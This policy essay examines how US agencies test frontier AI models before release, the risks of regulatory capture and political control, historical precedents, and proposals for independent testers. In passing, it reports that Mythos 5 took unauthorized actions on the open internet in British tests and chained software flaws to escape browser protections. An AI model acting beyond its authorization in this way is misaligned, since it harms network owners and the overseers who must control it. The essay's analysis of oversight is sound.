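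Pre-release testing seems to have had little effect on the decision. American officials and UK AISI had helped attack Fable's safeguards before its launch, and CAISI had apparently tested the model days before the shutdown. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the outcome depended more on a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog described export law as an awkward basis for the restriction. In May 2025, the government had withdrawn the rule that would have put model weights on its export control list.

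An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security apparatus "is hardened", according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. This suggests that the government wanted time to prepare its own defenses. That is a serious reason, since a hostile state with Mythos could do great damage to an unprepared government. But hospitals and companies were also unprepared, and the shutdown took away a tool they could have used to find their own weaknesses.

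On 19 June, a week after the directive, some NSA analysts learned that they too would lose access to Mythos 5. The agency's red teams also lost the model, reportedly because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. One person familiar with the matter thought the agency might still have access to earlier versions. The administration had restricted the model to protect national security, but the restriction interrupted work meant to find holes in the country's most sensitive networks. The NSA depended on a company's service like any other customer, and nobody seems to have exempted it in time.

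That month, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch, although an official had said two weeks earlier that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause its release. A source told Axios that officials made the request because the new model had "Mythos-like" capability.

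On 26 June, about 20 companies received GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had shared their participation with the government. The approved organizations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI complied but objected to making such restrictions routine, because they keep the best tools from users, including network defenders. The administration cleared a broad release by 8 July, a delay of about two weeks.

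### What a head start is worth

The case for early access is that a model that can find software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so defenders should have it first. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic reported that Mythos chained four flaws to break out of a web browser's protections and into the underlying computer, which the company said would have taken experts weeks. It would be reckless to let the Pentagon learn of such a capability from an attacker. Uren (2026), in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model*, adds that the NSA and US Cyber Command need models from every American lab because nobody knows which company will lead next.

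The benefit of the head start depends on how fast people can repair software. Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws by the time Anthropic announced it, and more than 99% still had no patch, according to a May issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). Finding flaws is now faster than fixing them, because someone has to confirm each one, write a fix and persuade customers to install it, which often takes more than 30 days.

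A longer period would help the defenders, but it would also give the NSA's offensive teams more time with a capability that their targets lack. This is the main difficulty with letting one agency handle testing, defense and offense. If the government could use a covered model only for testing and defense, the case for 60 or 90 days would be much stronger.

Offensive use isn't wrong in itself. Spying on hostile governments is part of the NSA's job, and a better tool may let it do so while putting fewer people at risk. But an AI agent that breaks into a foreign power station by mistake, or damages a network it was only supposed to study, could start a crisis. An unreleased model is more likely to make such mistakes, because fewer people have had time to find its faults. The British tests in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the open internet are a reason to take this risk seriously.

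Surveillance is a less obvious danger. Kosiba promised that people would "double-, triple-check" the agency's use of AI to make sure it complied with the law. That promise is much less reassuring for a million outputs a day than for a few hundred, since models are used because people can't read everything themselves. A check for legality would also miss the lawful uses that worried Amodei.

The danger for companies is that the government will pick favorites. GPT-5.6 is good at programming and biology as well as security, so the approved companies gained a general commercial advantage. Two weeks is a short lead, but if a lab released a new model every two months and its partners always got access two weeks early, they would have a better model than their competitors almost a quarter of the time. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, has asked whether Anthropic's selective access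 to Mythos could break antitrust law.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a worse hypothetical scenario, in which officials secretly approve one political party as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other. Nothing suggests that this has happened, and the lab would have to cooperate. But the White House has refused to publish the framework, and without public rules or disclosure, outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

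The secrecy also limits democratic debate about the state's own powers. While only the government has a model, there is usually no system card or product, so journalists and most legislators can't ask informed questions about what an agency might do with it. For a model that will be released, this lasts a month or two. But labs also build models they never plan to release. If the NSA gets access to those, as some analysts recommend for good safety reasons, the public may never learn what the agency can do.

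## Whether closeness becomes capture

Voters can't see what officials do with an unreleased model, so they have to trust the people who test it. Political scientists call it capture when a public body persistently serves the interests of those it oversees instead of the public interest. Closeness alone isn't capture, since evaluators could hardly test a lab's filters without talking to the people who built them.

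### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often seek regulation because a government can keep out their competitors. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be stricter where trucks threatened the railroads' business and looser where many farmers owned trucks.

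Industries may also want weak rules, or none. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), editors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss include this case in their account of capture and set a demanding standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about, because a bad policy may otherwise be a mistake.

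Other writers use "capture" more loosely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines it as the process through which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. By that definition, even CAISI's work with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent might count, although it gave the public a safer product. Carpenter and Moss's definition is more useful for judging testers because it depends on whether the public lost anything.

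Money is the most familiar route to capture, even without bribes. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. The request may well be public-spirited, but an agency that needs a company's help with its budget has a reason to avoid embarrassing that company.

Hiring between AI labs and government testing bodies can also influence evaluations. An evaluator who hopes to join a lab may hesitate to write a harsh report about it, and one hired from a lab may go easy on former colleagues.

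Dependence on the lab for information is harder to avoid, because the lab knows its model best and decides what to show. The Pentagon has accepted much of this dependence by paying labs to forecast the risks of their own models.

A shared outlook is the hardest form of capture to detect, since nobody has to do anything improper. Evaluators and lab researchers read the same papers and may agree on which dangers are serious. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, points out that capture need not involve corruption.

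The two works disagree about who would do the capturing. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI is especially prone to capture by big technology companies, because the technology changes fast, companies know far more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. It predicts pressure from many other groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers, universities and the healthcare industry.

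All these theories assume that the firm influences the state, but the state can also change the firm's behavior, as the Pentagon tried to do when Anthropic kept two limits on the use of Claude. A sign of this would be the lab's products and policies drifting toward what officials want. Both kinds of influence can occur at once, for example if a lab loosens its usage policy to please the Pentagon while its lobbyists persuade the Commerce Department to test less.

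Government ownership would make the two even harder to separate. The Jerusalem Post reported in June 2026 that President Trump was considering having the government take stakes in AI firms. A government that owned part of a lab could lose money when its own testers delayed a release, and would also have a shareholder's influence over the lab.

### What AI policy experts have seen

Companies do much of their lobbying in private, so one way to study it is to ask people who have watched it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues carried out 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups in America and Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve,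 then showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

Agenda-setting, which means steering officials toward some problems and away from others, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. Nine mentioned companies withholding or selecting information, and seven mentioned the deference officials show to technical experts and famous executives. Only four cited donations and gifts. These experts evidently thought control over what officials hear matters more than payments to them, although lobbying and research grants cost money too.

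Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, which is the kind of capture Stigler described. Most did not believe that American AI policy was already captured. They disagreed about what the public interest required. They named 14 goals for regulation, but only one, preventing harm, came up in more than seven interviews. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, that disagreement makes capture hard to prove.

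As an example of agenda-setting, an AI ethics researcher argued that the attention to text and image generators lets military and surveillance uses go ignored, and that companies encourage this by treating such uses as somebody else's problem.

The study is good evidence of what worried well-placed people in early 2024, but it can't show whether CAISI is captured. The interviews took place six months before the first testing agreements and more than a year before the defense contracts. They were about regulation, and CAISI doesn't regulate. People may have mentioned some methods only because they saw them on the list. The number of interviews in which a method came up also doesn't measure how well it works.

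*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a more recent and harsher study, analyzed news coverage of large AI events and found 27 known patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares the methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are decent evidence that companies try to influence officials but weaker evidence that they succeed, because an executive's speech at a summit can fit a pattern even if ministers ignore it.

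### What the labs mean by safety

Companies can also influence officials by changing what words mean. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that AI labs have loosened the meaning of "safety" and that this lowers the standards for military systems. Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who criticized the labs' risk forecasts for the Pentagon, wrote the paper with Sarah Myers West, her colleague at the AI Now Institute.

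Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, thought that engineers should measure a risk but that in a democracy the public's representatives should decide how much of it people accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. Once a society has agreed on such a limit, an engineer can say whether a particular plant is safe enough. No society has agreed on one for AI, so the labs have been choosing their own.

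According to Khlaaf and West, the labs then adopted the terms of safety engineering without their content. A safety case is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one defined setting. Google DeepMind uses the safety case to set the target, though its purpose is to show that a system meets a target. Labs also make claims about models not causing "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a number.

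Engineers in other industries grade a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, by how often it fails when needed. The lowest of four grades allows between one and ten failures in 100 uses, and the highest allows at most one in 10,000. A model that identified military vehicles correctly 97 times in 100 might do very well on a benchmark, but it would reach only the lowest grade as a safety function.

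An officer responsible for approving a system may read that it has a safety case and has passed red-teaming, and wrongly assume that these terms mean what they mean for a missile. General tests increase this risk, because a model's score on puzzles is weak evidence of how well it will pick targets. For the same reason, aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs and have no test for aircraft in general.

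The best reply is that the labs and CAISI are mostly testing for something different. An evaluator who asks a model for help with a nerve agent wants to know what a stranger could do with a product that millions of people can use. A traditional safety case needs a defined application and setting, which a general-purpose model lacks. Khlaaf and West accept that capability tests can be useful, but treat many of the dangers as speculative. That view was easier to defend in April 2025 than a year later, when Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in real software.

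The labs also can't lower military standards by themselves. The Pentagon has its own safety standard, MIL-STD-882, and can apply it to anything it buys, whatever the seller calls its tests. In the best documented dispute, Anthropic was stricter than the Pentagon about whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center described the government's response as a warning to the rest of the industry.

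Still, the reply doesn't answer an important part of the argument. A good result from CAISI doesn't show that a model can tell a fuel truck from a missile launcher, but an official in a hurry to buy may treat it as if it did.

### How to recognize capture

Frequent meetings between testers and labs fit almost any explanation. Better evidence would be events that are likely under one explanation and unlikely under another.

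| Sign | Ordinary cooperation | Capture by the labs | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | Change when a lab corrects an error | Get milder when a lab complains | Get milder or harsher when an official complains |
| Publication | Waits until the lab has fixed a flaw | Stops when the results would hurt a lab | Stops or resumes on orders from above |
| Vendors | All labs face the same tests | Labs with influence get easier tests | Friends of the administration do well and its critics do badly |
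| Staff | Move both ways under conflict-of-interest rules | Leave for labs they treated gently | Keep or lose their jobs according to their loyalties |

### CAISI's record

The public can't compare CAISI's drafts with its final reports to the labs, so there is no direct evidence of whether CAISI softens its findings. Transformer pointed out in July 2026 that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI discovered and none from CAISI. This could be an indirect sign of capture, but CAISI may instead be overstretched, or the labs may have left out some of its findings.

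CAISI is overstretched. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, its usual $10 million plus half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Lack of money is therefore enough to explain the difference in results. It could also make capture more likely later, because a small team relies more on what the labs choose to tell it.

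The halt to CAISI's public reports in June 2026 looks like political control. Administration officials ordered it, and there is no public sign that the labs had asked for it. The halt seems to have had at least one exception. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page of the renamed center, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after news of the halt. The assessment's title uses the name CAISI, so it probably appeared before the center was renamed in the fall. An exception for a Chinese model suits the American labs that compete with it, but it fits the administration's aim of beating China equally well.

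The most obvious conflict of interest arose in early 2025. Axios (2025) reported that the administration was planning to fire probationary staff at the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, and most of its employees were on probation. Elon Musk was leading DOGE, the government's cost-cutting effort. During the same period, his company xAI signed an agreement to work with the institute, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). Evaluators who might lose their jobs to DOGE had a strong reason to go easy on xAI. The institute escaped the cuts because of its staff's technical skills, pushback from Congress and support from the technology industry. No published evidence shows that xAI got easier treatment.

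The changes of leadership are better evidence of who controls the center. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead it. Burns was a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. He was out after four days. The White House had realized that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report that MeriTalk summarized. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gave the department's account, which was that Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department decided on someone else.

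The objection to Burns seems to have been that he had worked at Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already declared a supply chain risk. Experience at a lab was evidently no bar to a senior post, since the center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI. One could defend the decision as a precaution against capture, because Burns would have been in charge of testing models that his recent colleagues had built, but he could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic, which is the usual remedy.

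His replacement, Chris Fall, had spent much of his career in government and defense research, including senior posts at the Office of Naval Research. Fall had been in the job for three months when his resignation became public on 20 July. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but there was still no permanent director in November. Three testing chiefs had left in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

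With only an acting director, the center is badly placed to resist pressure. The labs could stop providing their models, and Transformer noted that nobody at the labs or in the federal government is legally obliged to heed the center's findings. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that this could mute the center's findings in deference to the technology industry, while others thought it might bring the center more prominence and money.

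The public record contains much better evidence of political control than of capture by the labs. The administration removed Burns and stopped the reports, and neither decision clearly helped the industry. Britain's institute has also drawn closer to the state, though with less upheaval. Its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister.

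But companies can benefit from political control if they have influence over the politicians. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his White House post in March 2026, persuaded Trump to delay the June order on AI testing. According to the Brennan Center, he dropped his opposition once the review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Some AI developers had also made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who doesn't oversee AI testing.

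In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", but the administration didn't explain how it would monitor them. In October he met the companies' leaders and then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Because these companies can make their case to the president, they have little need to capture a center with a $10 million budget.

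Even this falls short of what Carpenter and Moss would require to call it capture. The companies wanted different things, and one of them lost access to its customers for more than two weeks. The shorter review period is the best candidate for capture because, after a well-connected investor objected, it moved policy in a direction that many in the industry wanted. Whether the public lost by it depends on how much testers could have found in the other 60 days.

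### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US government has previously made one agency responsible for both promoting a technology and overseeing its safety. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission, which already made the country's nuclear weapons, to help private companies develop nuclear power and to decide whether their reactors were safe.

The two duties came into conflict within two years. A group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. In June 1956 the commission's safety advisers reported that they didn't have enough information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The commission initially kept their report from the public, and it approved construction that August. In 1957 Congress gave the advisers a permanent place in law and made their reports on reactors public. Some of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody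 outside the plant was hurt.

Around 1970, small-scale experiments in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might fail to reach an overheating reactor core. The officials developing the next generation of reactors also controlled the money for this safety research, and publication didn't remove that conflict of interest. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the government's experts testified to doubts that their superiors had played down.

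Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, while weapons work and reactor development went to another agency and later to the Department of Energy. The people who judged reactors no longer worked for the people who wanted them built, but their habits changed more slowly because much of the staff came from the old commission. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived.

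CAISI has a milder version of the same dual role. NIST calls the center "industry's primary point of contact" in the government and also assigns it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign rules. The NSA's position is closer to the old commission's, because the agency both judges dangerous models and wants to use them.

The comparison fails for two reasons. The Atomic Energy Commission could refuse a license, so its leniency directly affected what companies built, whereas CAISI can't stop a release. Government scientists had also invented nuclear technology and long knew more about it than the utilities did, but AI companies know more about AI than the government does. One interviewee in a study by Wei and colleagues did compare AI to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, but only because AI has so few leading experts without ties to companies, a shortage that splitting an agency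 in two wouldn't fix.

### The Pentagon's operational test office

By the early 1980s, critics in Congress had concluded that the armed services could not be trusted to test the weapons they wanted to buy. The services tended to schedule realistic trials late, when canceling a program would be embarrassing. In 1983 Congress created an independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to the secretary of defense and to Congress. A major weapon can't normally enter full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective in combat.

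The office soon proved useful. The Army had spent about $1.8 billion on the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that performed badly in realistic trials. The director reported the results, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the gun in August 1985. The director couldn't have canceled it alone, but Weinberger would have found it awkward to go ahead when Congress had the same report.

The office became somewhat less open in early 2022, when it began putting certain findings in a version of its annual report that the public can't read. On 28 May 2025, Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to about 45 and give up its contractors. He said that it duplicated other work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon signed its contract with OpenAI less than three weeks later. The timing doesn't prove a connection, but the cut removed people who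 could have checked how AI performs in realistic military use, the kind of test Khlaaf and West say is missing.

This precedent is partly encouraging because an honest tester survived for four decades inside the buyer's own department, with a legal right to see the tests and a direct line to Congress. But the law that protected the office's existence didn't keep the secretary from halving its staff. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the center harder to abolish but might not protect it from similar cuts.

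The comparison also has limits. The test office checks whether a weapon works for the soldiers who will use it, while CAISI is mostly concerned with harm to everyone else. The office's leverage comes from the decision to start full production, which happens once in a program that may last decades. A lab replaces its models every few months and has millions of other customers, so a delay at the Pentagon wouldn't keep a dangerous model off the market.

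### Boeing and the aviation regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these people individually, but from 2009 Boeing chose and managed them itself, in a dedicated unit. The unit grew to about 1,500 people, overseen by an FAA office of little more than 40.

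For the 737 MAX, Boeing designed software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing made it more powerful during development, and key people at the FAA didn't learn of the change or didn't grasp what it meant. The FAA also agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

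Investigators for the House transportation committee later found that Boeing had surveyed the members of its unit in 2016, and that 39% of those who answered reported undue pressure. The unit's members were doing the FAA's work, but Boeing paid their salaries and could decide their promotions.

A December 2020 law gave the FAA the right to approve each member of such a unit. It also restricted the FAA from delegating certification of new safety-critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about them. These changes addressed the design failures behind the crashes, but Boeing's problems went beyond design. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX over Oregon because workers had not reinstalled four bolts.

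The FAA's failure is a warning about relying on the remedy Congress chose for nuclear power. Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's mandate in 1996, but the agency still missed the danger because it depended on the company for its information. AI evaluators are in a similar position when they rely on a lab to describe its own safeguards. Even if CAISI had no mandate to promote the industry, its small staff would still have to trust much of what the labs told it.

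However, the FAA had delegated a power that it could take back, and it grounded the 737 MAX in the United States for 20 months. CAISI has no such power. Plane crashes are also hard to miss, and investigators can usually work out the cause from the wreckage, whereas nobody may ever connect a cyberattack to the model the attacker used. A weak test of a model could therefore go unnoticed for much longer than a weak test of an airliner. Engineers also design airliners so that a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Evaluators have no such target for a model that can break into a hospital's computers, so a lab and a tester can agree on every result and still disagree about whether the model is safe enough to release.

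## Proposals for keeping testing independent

A plan to keep AI testing independent can fail as the FAA reform did, by removing one kind of dependence and leaving another. So it helps to ask the same five questions about every plan.

1. Who pays the tester? A tester that lives on fees from labs has a reason to please them, and one that lives on a military budget has a reason to please the military.
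2. Who can overrule it? This includes anyone who can fire its head, cut its staff or stop its reports.
3. Does it have deep access? To learn what a model can do, a tester needs versions without safeguards and enough time to examine them.
4. Do the results reach the public? A summary counts if it is specific enough for someone to act on.
5. May anyone use the test material for operations or purchasing? The material includes the model, the flaws it finds and what evaluators learn about its abilities.

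Measures that make testing more independent can also limit a tester's access. A lab will more readily hand over a model without safeguards if the findings stay unpublished, and officials will more readily share classified information with a tester the Pentagon trusts.

### Research centers as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists published its plan on 9 October 2026. The plan would keep the classified benchmark that President Trump ordered in June but add assessors to check the NSA's work. The Pentagon would choose them from the federally funded research and development centers, which contractors run. The plan names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

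Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal follows the example of FedRAMP, the program through which the government approves cloud services after an outside assessor examines them. Cloud companies pay their own FedRAMP assessors, but the research centers would take no money from the labs. The Federation argues that the centers would have no stake in whether a model gets the "covered" label, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work.

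That argument holds for the labs, but it doesn't address the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that these centers depend on federal support and must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that provides it. This relationship is presumed to bring several benefits, including independent and objective advice. It may well do so when an agency wants an honest opinion on a radar, but such advice is harder to count on when it concerns the agency's own judgment.

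The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' center, so under the plan that center could be checking a standard set by the agency it depends on. The Pentagon's research and engineering office sponsors the other three centers, and since August 2025 it has also overseen CDAO, which buys the models. The label prompts the government to ask for early access, so an agency that wants "access to all the models" benefits from a low threshold. Even an honest assessor that depends on that agency might not press hard for a higher one.

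The centers are still somewhat independent of their sponsors because their staff work for a university or a nonprofit company. The plan would be better at catching mistakes than at resisting pressure, since a second team of specialists might well notice that ten machines in a benchmark are broken. Using Energy Department laboratories could strengthen it. They don't answer to the defense secretary, and they have secure buildings and nuclear expertise. Most are also federally funded research centers, and ten already belong to CAISI's taskforce.

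The main objection is delay, because the NSA has at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it. If an assessor needed ten days to repeat the tests and write a report, that would use a third of the time. The Federation accepts that its plan takes time and money but considers this manageable, since the centers already have contracts, cleared staff and secure facilities.

In the other half of the plan, NIST would consult the directors of the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A company that runs a power grid might qualify because an attack on it would cut off electricity to millions of people. A rejected company could point to the criterion it thought it had met, and officials would find it harder to favor a friend. Published criteria might help an attacker guess who has an unreleased model, though the largest banks and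 cloud companies are already obvious guesses.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a civilian laboratory that would work for the Commerce Department, evaluate models and recruit from the same pool of people as the industry. This would end the Pentagon's role as funder. But the laboratory would also be expected to help American companies remain the world's trusted source of AI, so it would combine testing with promotion, as CAISI does now.

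### A civilian tester with its own law

CAISI exists because successive commerce secretaries have chosen to keep it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in June 2026, would establish CAISI in law. According to Transformer, the bill would raise its funding to $20 million, about a quarter of what Britain's institute gets. Lawmakers wanted more, but a procedural rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. An earlier draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have authorized $100 million.

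The June bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST, and some lawmakers have considered moving it out of the Commerce Department. Commerce's main mission is economic growth, which gives them a reason to look elsewhere. One option they have discussed is the Department of War, which has plenty of expertise in military uses of AI, but the move would put the civilian tester and the military buyer under the same secretary. The Energy Department would be a better choice in that respect, although it too uses AI for national security.

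A statute can't fully protect a tester from the president. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to shield the heads of agencies from dismissal, and the Pentagon's test office kept its legal mandate while losing half its staff. A law can do more by specifying the tester's duties. If it required CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation within 90 days of a model's release, officials could no longer stop the reports with just an instruction, as they could in June 2026. They would have to break the law or persuade Congress to change it.

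The usual objection is that a civilian body lacks classified information and cleared staff. CAISI already borrows both, and the nuclear classifier shows that borrowing can work. But borrowing involves buyers in testing again, because the Pentagon is one of the agencies that lend experts. A statute would also have to address this, for example by letting the Pentagon lend only specialists who don't work on procurement.

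### Senator Warner's bill

Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would make testing compulsory and assign it to the NSA. At least 21 days before releasing a frontier model, a company would have to give the agency's AI Security Center access to the model, including its weights and the software needed to run it.

The definition of a frontier model is wider than the one in the June order. It covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A model that could help someone make a virus would count even if it were poor at hacking.

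Warner's bill would divide the work between the NSA and a new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST. The board would develop the process for deciding which capabilities are dangerous enough to matter. The NIST director, the commerce and treasury secretaries, and the heads of CISA and the NSA would each choose one or more members, and the commerce secretary would add outside experts, some of them from AI companies. Members would have to disclose their financial ties publicly and stay out of decisions that could benefit them or their employers. These provisions address much of the complaint that one official both sets the standard and applies it. But the bill doesn't limit how many members each official may choose, and the board decides by majority vote, so a commerce secretary could appoint enough allies to control its votes.

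Under the bill, the NSA would run a "test-bed", a secure environment where infrastructure operators and qualified independent experts could try a model before its release. A water company, for example, could learn whether the model can break into its pumps. Researchers could publish their work, except where the agency needed to protect classified information or companies' proprietary information. Much of what a tester learns about an unreleased model is arguably proprietary, so how much researchers could publish would depend on how the agency interpreted that exception. The bill requires the NSA to share guidance with developers, who may ignore it, but doesn't require the agency to publish its findings.

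The bill is weaker on the use of test material than the June order, which at least promises some "use" requirements. Nothing in the bill's testing section stops the NSA from using a model in operations. The bill also directs the NSA to make the test-bed available to other federal agencies that cover the cost. CDAO is part of a federal agency, so the Pentagon's buyers could apparently pay to try a model three weeks before anyone could buy it.

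Holding the weights would also let the NSA keep using a model during a government restriction, without the lab being able to see what the agency was doing. When the government restricted Mythos 5 in June 2026, some NSA analysts lost access because they were using it through a company's service.

A government copy of a model's weights could also leak. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and attackers soon used one of them in the WannaCry ransomware attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. A stolen frontier model would be more useful to a criminal than any single tool, because it could keep finding new software flaws. Labs can lose their weights too, but each additional copy increases the risk of theft.

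Enforcement would be mild. Before taking action, the attorney general would have to give a company seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over, and withdrawing an open-weight model achieves little. After that, the fine would be at least $100,000 a day. A year of minimum fines would total $36.5 million, or about 0.4% of the $10 billion in annualized revenue that OpenAI reported in June 2025. A large lab could choose to pay rather than comply, though few would want the publicity.

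### Three proposals for a regulator

Three other proposals, none of which was law on 4 December 2026, would go further than testing. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model without setting binding federal safety standards for all models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for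 18 months.

Evaluators who work inside a lab would have the deepest access of any tester discussed here, because they could watch a model during training instead of waiting for a finished copy. They would also socialize with the people they were evaluating, which could compromise their independence. Boeing's in-house approvers had the same problem, but Boeing also paid them, whereas a government evaluator's salary would not depend on the lab.

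A regulator in Commerce would be outside the defense secretary's chain of command, but defense agencies could still take part in its tests, as CAISI's taskforce shows. The final texts would therefore need a rule on who may take part and what they may take from the tests.

The power to block a model would solve the problem that labs can ignore CAISI, but it would also give an administration a new way to press a lab. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms in February 2026, the government had to stretch procurement law to punish it. An official who could withhold approval from the company's next model could have punished it less openly, and might have presented the decision as a safety precaution. The risk is smaller if the regulator must give written reasons, decide by a fixed date and defend its decision in court, where the company can see the evidence. Congress has to weigh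 this risk against the danger of leaving nobody able to stop a release.

### Auditors that the labs hire

The administration has preferred private auditing. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that no enforcement mechanism has been announced.

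The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the signed text, which describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An internal team makes sure the monitoring works. The company then partners with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the monitoring works, and an independent committee of its board receives the reports.

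The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House met with the six companies (SpaceX attended for xAI). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for their controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

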